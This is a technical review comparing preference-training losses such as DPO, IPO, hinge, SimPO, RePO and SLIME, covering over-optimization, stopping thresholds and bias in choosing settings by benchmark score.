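Rafailov and colleagues studied preference training on a small artificial problem in which a recurrent network chose one of three actions at each step. They trained the network to imitate a preferred sequence of actions, then trained it on one preference pair. Under DPO, IPO and a SLiC-style hinge, both sequences in the pair lost probability, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability. SLiC-HF's summaries grew longer, which may be the same problem in real text.

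### When a fall in likelihood is harmless

The chosen responses can become less likely without the model getting worse. Before preference training, developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen responses. If it learns their distribution exactly, the average change in their log-probability during preference training equals minus the KL divergence of the new model from the fine-tuned one. KL divergence can't be negative, so any change to the model's output probabilities makes the chosen responses less likely on average.

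Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each, and each makes up half of the chosen responses in the data. If training then moves the model to 80% A and 20% B, the average log-probability of the chosen responses changes by 0.5 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.5 log(0.2/0.5) = −0.22 nats, even if A is the better answer.

Rafailov and colleagues found that quality first rose and then declined as the chosen responses lost probability. They conclude that some of this loss is necessary for improvement in this setup. The argument is weaker when the chosen responses are better than what the reference model usually writes. If 80% of the chosen responses were answer A, the same change to the model would raise their average log-probability by 0.19 nats.

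A large fall in a response's probability can also come from very few tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured how DPO changed each token's log-probability in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changes were within 2.5 nats up or down, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. A particular wording can therefore become far less likely while the model still writes similar answers in other words. This helps explain why DPO can improve answers while lowering the probability of the chosen responses. But if the affected token is the first word of a refusal, the same fall could make the model much less likely to refuse.

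### Supervised terms and their cost

A supervised term with weight λ on the chosen response adds λ‖g⁺‖² to the change in that response's log-probability at each step. In the example with a dot product of 5, with the margin loss at full weight, the chosen log-probability changes by −1 + 4λ per step and the rejected one by −4 + 5λ. At λ = 0.25, the chosen log-probability stays constant and the margin grows by 2.75 per step instead of 3.

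Once the pair passes a hinge's threshold, only the supervised term still acts. It raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 nat per step and that of the rejected one by 1.25, so the margin shrinks again. In general, the supervised term changes the margin by λ(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻), which is negative exactly when the margin loss makes the chosen response less likely. The two terms therefore push the margin in opposite directions on the pairs where the chosen response most needs protection.

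In Yuan and colleagues' TL;DR runs, the methods with an explicit term for the chosen response, including SLiC-HF, raised its log-probability. Razin and colleagues found that adding such a term also prevented the fall in refusals. Refusal rates rose more when they dropped the term and trained on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, as measured by a length-adjusted CHES score. This suggests filtering the data where possible, though doing so here meant discarding 95% of the pairs.

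Im and colleagues measured the effect in general chat training on UltraFeedback. They compared DPO, a supervised version of it, DPOP and their own N-DPO. DPOP adds a penalty only while the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. N-DPO normalizes DPO's scores by length and penalizes any change in the sum of the two responses' length-normalized probabilities. Each table cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the average change in points across seven knowledge and reasoning tests.

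| Training | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 / – | 18.8 / – | 4.5 / – |
| DPO | 23.7 / −2.8 | 21.7 / −3.3 | 9.0 / −1.6 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1 / +3.9 | 4.1 / +0.5 | 2.7 / −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2 / +0.8 | 15.9 / +1.4 | 4.4 / +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −1.0 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 9.9 / +0.7 |

The supervised term lowered the win rate on all three models, as it did when Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO. On Llama, the win rate fell far below the untrained model's, perhaps because the term teaches the model to imitate responses that are worse than its own. The Llama model trained with the term also ranked only 38% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 75% after plain DPO. This would be expected if the supervised term was working against the margin.

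N-DPO did better than plain DPO on both measures, probably because its penalty doesn't require the chosen response to keep gaining probability. The same penalty worked less well with SimPO. It slightly lowered the win rate on Mistral and Llama. On OLMo, it raised the win rate from 5.2% to 8.7% but lowered performance on the other tests by 4.1 points.

Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each response's gradient by its norm, which guarantees that a small step never makes the chosen response less likely or the rejected one more likely. In the example, the chosen response's log-probability would rise by 0.33 nats and the rejected one's would fall by 0.5. The method would require computing the two gradients separately for every pair, and Yuan and colleagues leave it as a proposal.

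### SLIME: a hard cutoff with two protective terms

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines a cutoff on the margin with separate terms for the two responses, and uses no reference model. In the table, a⁺ is the chosen response's average log-probability per token, M is the margin between the chosen and rejected responses' averages, and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is a smooth version of max(0, z).

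| Purpose | Term at the default settings | Once M reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold up the chosen response | −0.1 a⁺ | Keeps pushing at constant strength |
| Protect rejected tokens | 0.1 × average of softplus(−log π(token) − 1.25)^2.5 | Keeps pushing, mostly on improbable tokens |
| Widen the margin | max(0, 1.5 − M) · σ(2.5(1 − M)) | Zero |

The margin term multiplies a hinge by a logistic curve. The size of its gradient is about 1.2 at a margin of 0 and 0.8 at a margin of 1, and it drops from 0.22 to zero at the cutoff of 1.5. Afanasyev and Iov say the cutoff prevents over-optimization, but the other two terms still apply beyond it. The term for rejected tokens narrows the margin, so it can bring a pair back below the cutoff.

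That term also limits how far the rejected response can fall before the cutoff. Its upward push on a token grows as the token becomes less likely, and below a probability of about 1.5% it exceeds the strongest downward push the margin term can apply to the same token.

The cutoff of 1.5 nats per token is high compared with the targets Meng and colleagues chose for SimPO, the largest of which was 0.8. Afanasyev and Iov don't report how many pairs reached 1.5, so the hard cutoff may have affected few of them.

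Three small base models were fine-tuned on a third of UltraFeedback, then given one epoch of preference training on the rest. Each cell shows the MT-Bench score out of 10, followed by the Arena-Hard win rate in percent.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.56 / 7.5 | 4.92 / 11.1 | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.49 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 / 32.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.93 / 39.8 |
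| Gemma 3 4B | 4.71 / 7.6 | 5.15 / 11.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score on every model. On Arena-Hard, its differences from DPO are close to the margin of error, and DPO was ahead on Llama. Afanasyev and Iov take SimPO's poor results as evidence that a pure margin loss makes models unlearn good responses. But they used the same SimPO settings for all three models, and SimPO is sensitive to its settings. They also don't report log-probabilities, which would show directly whether the chosen responses became less likely under SimPO and whether SLIME prevented it.

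Removing one part of the loss at a time on Gemma gave these results:

| Loss | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the chosen-response term | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| Without the rejected-token term | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the logistic factor | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the hard cutoff | 5.90 | 12.4 |

The chosen-response term helped most, whereas supervised terms did harm in Im and colleagues' experiments. SLIME gives its term a small weight and starts from a base model fine-tuned on the same kind of data, so imitating the chosen responses could do less harm. Removing the hard cutoff made the smallest difference, at 0.25 points on MT-Bench. Changing the exponent in the rejected-token term from 2.5 to 2 lowered the score by 0.39 points, and lowering the exponent further to 1.5 raised the score by 0.10, so a difference of 0.25 could easily be noise.

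## Whether training with a stopping point degrades less

In summarization experiments, models trained with a hinge loss did not keep their quality longer than models trained with DPO, which suggests that over-optimization doesn't come mainly from widening margins that are already wide enough. IPO, which also pushes margins back down when they exceed its target, did better, but part of its advantage may come from the target's value rather than from this push.

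### DPO, IPO and a hinge on summaries

Rafailov and colleagues compared the three losses in their 2024 study of over-optimization. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write TL;DR summaries, then trained them for one epoch on 92,000 human comparisons. They trained each model with each loss at seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

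With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the models' KL divergence from the reference model increased. In the loosely constrained runs, the summaries were best after a quarter of the epoch and then got worse while the divergence kept growing. A quarter of the epoch was about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150, so the decline began soon after warmup ended.

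The hinge runs behaved much like the DPO runs. IPO generally ended with a lower divergence at the same β and declined less. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimization. Under every loss, the smallest model moved much further from its reference and started to decline almost at once. DPO and the hinge also showed the rise and fall on a different model and dataset, Gemma 2 2B trained on Anthropic's human preference data.

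Rafailov and colleagues fitted the results with a curve from earlier work on reward models:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here R is judged quality, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a peak more strongly than they support this particular formula.

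Longer summaries can't explain the whole decline. Training the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but the model still over-optimized, perhaps more than before.

For DPO and the hinge, neither the training loss nor the share of correctly ranked pairs was clearly related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both the training measures and the win rate. A developer therefore can't conclude from a hinge loss close to zero that the summaries are good, or that it is time to end the run.

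### Where each loss stops at the same β

The hinge in these runs reaches zero at a reference-relative margin of 1/β nats, so lowering β both loosens the constraint and moves the stopping point further away. The hinge runs with the most room to over-optimize therefore also had the most distant thresholds.

Rafailov and colleagues used β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 in their small artificial problem. The table shows what those values would require for a chosen and a rejected summary of 40 tokens each if both moved equally far.

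| β | Hinge threshold | Average change in each token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 nats | About 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | About 12% |
| 0.01 | 100 nats | A factor of 3.5 |

Few pairs are likely to reach the 100-nat threshold in one epoch. Agarwal and colleagues' logistic run on the TL;DR comparisons had an average margin of about 73 nats after roughly ten epochs, though with a different model and a larger β. Below the threshold, the hinge's weight is constant and DPO's falls only from 0.5 to 0.27, so the two losses should produce similar models. The threshold can matter only when β is large enough for many pairs to reach it, and a large β already restrains DPO.

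IPO's advantage needs a different explanation. The study writes its loss as (βD − 1)², where D is the reference-relative margin, so IPO's target for a labelled pair is also 1/β. But the losses balance conflicting labels differently. If 75% of raters would agree with the label on a typical pair, the margins that minimize the expected loss are:

| Loss | Best margin | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.10/β | 11 nats |
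| Hinge | 1/β | 10 nats |
| IPO | 0.5/β | 5 nats |

This matches the results, in which the hinge behaved like DPO and IPO stayed closer to the reference model. The match is only suggestive, because real agreement varies from pair to pair. Still, lower divergence at the same β isn't an advantage in itself, since a developer could get it from DPO by raising β. A fairer test would compare quality at the same divergence. If the large IPO models never moved as far as the DPO models that declined, their stability is weaker evidence about the effect of the loss's shape.

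The artificial problem tests the threshold more cleanly because it has only one preference pair, so no gradient remains once that pair passes the hinge's threshold. Probability still shifted to sequences outside the data at all three values of β. Apart from any effect of leftover momentum, this shift must have happened before the pair reached the threshold, when a stopping point has no effect. Rafailov and colleagues got noisy results when they repeated the experiment, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

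### A stopping point based on probability

A loss can also stop pushing when the responses in a pair have become too unlikely, whatever their margin. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by

w = [π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] · [π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

and cap w to prevent extreme values. (The paper's formula takes the larger of w and the cap, but the text describes a maximum.) The purpose is to make old pairs count as though the current model had written them. A pair that the current model would rarely write gets a small weight.

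Suppose the chosen response has lost 2 nats of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 6. The margin is 4 nats, so DPO at β = 0.01 still gives the pair a weight of 0.49, and a hinge gives it full weight. The new factor, w, is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, which nearly removes the pair. If the chosen response had instead gained 2 nats and the rejected one had lost 2, the margin would be the same but w would be 1. The method therefore responds to the joint fall in probability, which margin losses don't measure.

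Nguyen and colleagues tested a weighted version of DPO on TL;DR with Llama 3.2 3B, using two epochs and three random seeds. At β = 0.01, plain DPO, DPO with a supervised term and DPO with a length penalty all peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30 nats and kept its quality. The same reward model labelled the training data and judged the summaries, so disagreement between labeller and judge can't explain the other methods' decline.

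The gains elsewhere were smaller. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the weighted model's win rate was 6.3% and DPO's was 5.8%. Long responses may be a problem, because w depends on summed log-probabilities. If two 400-token responses each lose only 0.02 nats per token, w is about one ten-millionth.

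### A hinge on average scores and two warning signs

The hinge loss looked more stable than DPO in a study of chat models. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models for one epoch on UltraFeedback and a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs. They checked the models every 50 steps, using a reward model to compare answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

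Very wide margins were associated with worse answers, and Shi and colleagues say this was especially true of DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the UltraFeedback run. The hinge models declined less, but it's hard to attribute this to the threshold because the hinge loss differed in other ways. It used average log-probability per token, while DPO and IPO used sums, and it had an extra term that kept raising the chosen response's probability relative to the reference model. The six hinge runs varied the weight of this term but kept the threshold at 1.

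A threshold of 1 nat per token is high, at the top of the range Wu and colleagues tried for RePO and above every target Meng and colleagues chose for SimPO, so many pairs may never have reached it. Those that did would have reduced the updates only briefly, because Shi and colleagues ran Adam with a decay rate of 0.95, which restores most of the step size within about 100 steps.

IPO's poor results also conflict with its stability on the TL;DR summaries. Learning rates may explain the conflict, since Shi and colleagues used peak rates 10 to 20 times higher than Rafailov and colleagues did. Even with a finite target, large steps can damage the model before the margins reach it.

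The best answers came from models that gave the chosen responses a moderate probability. A quadratic curve fit the relationship between that probability and the win rate with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Answer length did not correlate significantly with the probability. But models that gave the chosen responses a higher probability did better on two sets of factual questions, so the best probability for factual recall is higher than the best one for chat.

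Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that a developer can measure during training without a judge. Both use the ten most likely next tokens at each position.

The entropy of those ten tokens measures how evenly they share their probability. It rises at first as the tokens in the chosen response lose probability to the others, then falls once the others have become more likely. With two candidates, for example, the entropy is 0.72 bits when the chosen token has an 80% share, 1 bit at 50%, and 0.72 bits again at 20%. The turn from rising to falling is therefore the warning sign, and in the DPO and IPO runs it often coincided with the peak in the win rate.

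The hinge runs had a different problem, which a developer watching only the entropy would have missed. Their entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the top ten tokens fell. If that total drops from 99% to 90%, a 200-token answer sampled without restrictions will contain about 20 tokens from outside the top ten instead of 2, which can make a model switch languages mid-answer.

A developer could use these signs to decide when to end a run, which a threshold on each pair's margin doesn't determine. Shi and colleagues suggest using them for automatic early stopping, but their evidence comes from comparing curves after the runs had finished.

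### Moving RePO's threshold

RePO's benchmark scores rose and then fell as Wu and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 1 nat per token, which is the most direct evidence that the position of a stopping point matters.

They describe the threshold's effect inconsistently, saying in one place that a small threshold filters out too few pairs and in another that a large threshold lets most pairs through. The second description matches the loss formula, in which a pair contributes only if its margin is below γ, so a smaller threshold removes more pairs. Only pairs that the model ranks wrongly contribute at γ = 0, and nearly every pair contributes by γ = 1.0.

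The answers are therefore worse on each side of the best threshold for a different reason. Below it, the model learns from too few pairs and its margins stay narrow. Above it, training widens the margins further while the answers get worse, which is over-optimization. Wu and colleagues also attribute the decline to excessive filtering, but that can only explain the results at low thresholds.

This shows that a nearer cutoff can prevent some over-optimization. It doesn't show that a hinge degrades more slowly than a logistic loss, because SimPO's target gives a similar peak when a developer varies γ. It also doesn't show how one model's quality changes during training, since each point is a separate one-epoch run.

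Wu and colleagues fitted the same curve as Rafailov and colleagues, with the average training margin in place of the square root of the KL divergence. They suggest the margin could replace KL divergence as a measure of over-optimization that takes less compute. It needs no reference model, but it stays the same when the scores of both responses fall equally.

RePO's best schedule lowers the threshold from 1.0 to 0.2 during the epoch, so a pair with a margin of 0.5 contributes if it appears in the first 62% of the epoch and is skipped after that. Margins also tend to widen during training, which further reduces the share of active pairs.

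The argument for strong updates early and weaker ones later also applies to a learning rate that falls faster. In a run of 467 steps with Adam's usual settings, a smaller gradient does lead to smaller steps, so the falling threshold may work partly as a faster learning-rate decay. Comparing it with a fixed threshold and a steeper learning-rate decay would separate the two effects.

### Differences between well-tuned losses

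When each loss is carefully tuned, their best results often differ little. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared eight losses after the same supervised fine-tuning. It tested at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss and setting. None of the eight is a hinge loss, but three have a finite target of some kind.

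The table gives win rates in percent for Llama 3.2 3B on 500 TL;DR posts and for Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard after training on UltraFeedback.

| Loss | Acts on | Finite target | TL;DR | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Margin | None | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Margin | On the margin | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Margin | None | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Margin | None | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Each response | None | 92.6 | 17.3 |
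| NCA | Each response | On the chosen response | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Each response and the margin | On each response | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Each response | None | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On TL;DR, sampling error is about 1.3 points, so only ASFT is clearly worse than the rest. On Arena-Hard, the four losses that act only on the margin beat the other four, and they did so with Mistral 7B too. IPO, which has a finite target, scored almost exactly the same as DPO, so the target made no comparable difference.

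Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses applied to each response separately waste updates on pairs that the model already ranks well. Suppose the chosen response has a scaled score of 3 and the rejected one has a score of 1. A logistic loss on the margin pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.12. With a separate logistic loss on each response, the magnitudes are 0.05 for the chosen score and 0.73 for the rejected one, because the rejected score is still positive. Most of that update lowers the overall level of the scores and does little to fix pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

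A threshold on the margin wouldn't remove this leftover pressure, because the separate losses don't depend on the margin. The explanation is still a hypothesis, though small controlled experiments support it.

The results of Gorbatovski and colleagues are compatible with those of Rafailov and colleagues, because the former compare the best run for each loss, while the TL;DR curves also show what happens to runs that go too far. A finite target could make poor settings less damaging without improving the best result. That benefit may be small for a developer with the budget for 24 runs per loss, but it matters more to one who has the budget for only one or two.

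### Repeated rounds of training

Developers can continue preference training on new pairs of responses, written by the current model and labeled by people or another model. Online methods do this throughout training, as in Guo and colleagues' (2024) work on feedback from AI judges. A hinge loss can also use new pairs, but its threshold then limits training much less.

Suppose a developer trains with a threshold of 10 nats relative to the reference model, then uses the trained model as the reference for the next round. Every pair starts the new round with a margin of zero, even if the previous round taught the model the same preference. Over five rounds, the loss can push the margin between two responses to 50 nats relative to the original model. Each 10-nat round multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about 22,000, so five rounds multiply them by about 5 × 10²¹. Updates on other pairs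 could increase the margin further.

Keeping the original reference model avoids this accumulation. If an early round has already widened a pair's margin to 10 nats, the pair contributes nothing when it appears again. The developer could also split the 10 nats across five rounds, with a threshold of 2 nats in each.

RePO has no reference model to reset, so the margin for any one pair doesn't accumulate in this way. But two responses from the same model often have similar average log-probabilities, so many new pairs start below the threshold. The hinge therefore keeps changing the model in every round, even though it doesn't push any single pair past that threshold.

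Fresh pairs offer one protection, but little of it applies to a hinge loss. Near a margin of zero, the curvature of the DPO and IPO losses acts as a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Nguyen and colleagues build on an earlier result that if the current model writes both responses, the average gradient of this penalty points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. A hinge loss has no curvature below its threshold, so it lacks this penalty even in online training. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which online training gave better quality for the same divergence but still over-optimized.

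Çağatan and Akgün tested online training without a reference model. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR by reinforcement learning, using the entropy-bonus objective behind part of SimPO's loss. A separate reward model scored each new summary, and a length-normalized bonus rewarded the language model for giving its own summary a low probability.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models of every size over-optimized, however large the bonus, although the same rate worked well with a KL penalty. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably but did about as well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its fine-tuned starting point, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸.

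A KL penalty grows as the model drifts from the reference model, which pulls it back. The entropy bonus also grows as the model's responses become less likely, but this rewards further drift. Reversing the sign of the entropy bonus stabilized the smallest model but not the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each setting had only one run, so some differences between sizes could be due to chance.

These experiments had no target margin or cutoff, so they don't test a stopping point. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's fixed target and fixed dataset help stabilize offline training. The fixed dataset and a low learning rate are more plausible reasons than the target, since larger targets made over-optimization worse in their offline runs at the higher learning rate.

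### Choosing the threshold by benchmark score

A threshold reduces the training pressure on individual pairs, but developers have to choose its value. In practice, they train models with several thresholds and keep the model with the best benchmark score. This search optimizes the model against the benchmark's judge, even though training uses no gradient from the judge.

Part of the resulting gain can be luck. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B have a standard error of about 1.3 points for the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2. If six thresholds were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would overstate the true win rate by 1.6 points on average. With 24 combinations of settings, the average overstatement would be 2.5 points. The real figures are probably lower, because all the models answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. Still, RePO's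 lead over SimPO on the length-controlled measure was at most 2.9 points.

More benchmark questions would reduce this error, but not a bias in the judge. Suppose true quality follows the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the distance from the starting model, and the judge adds a bonus of c·d for something that grows with that distance, such as answer length. The judge's curve then has the same form with a + c in place of a, so its peak is exp(c/b) times as far from the starting model as the true peak.

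| c/b | Chosen distance, relative to the best | True improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 82% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0% |

A small bias does little harm because quality changes slowly near its peak. A large bias can lead a developer to choose the threshold with the best benchmark score even though the whole improvement in quality has disappeared at that point. The choice would seem correct because scores would be lower at thresholds on either side.

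A fixed RePO threshold has only one value to tune, but a schedule that lowers the threshold during training has two, the starting value and the final value. Testing six options for each would take up to 36 runs.

Choosing the threshold with one judge and reporting results from another would expose some of this bias. Two judges can score the same model very differently, as they did with the SLiC-style model that Liu and colleagues trained on TL;DR. Tasks with checkable answers also help, which is why Gorbatovski and colleagues included mathematics problems.
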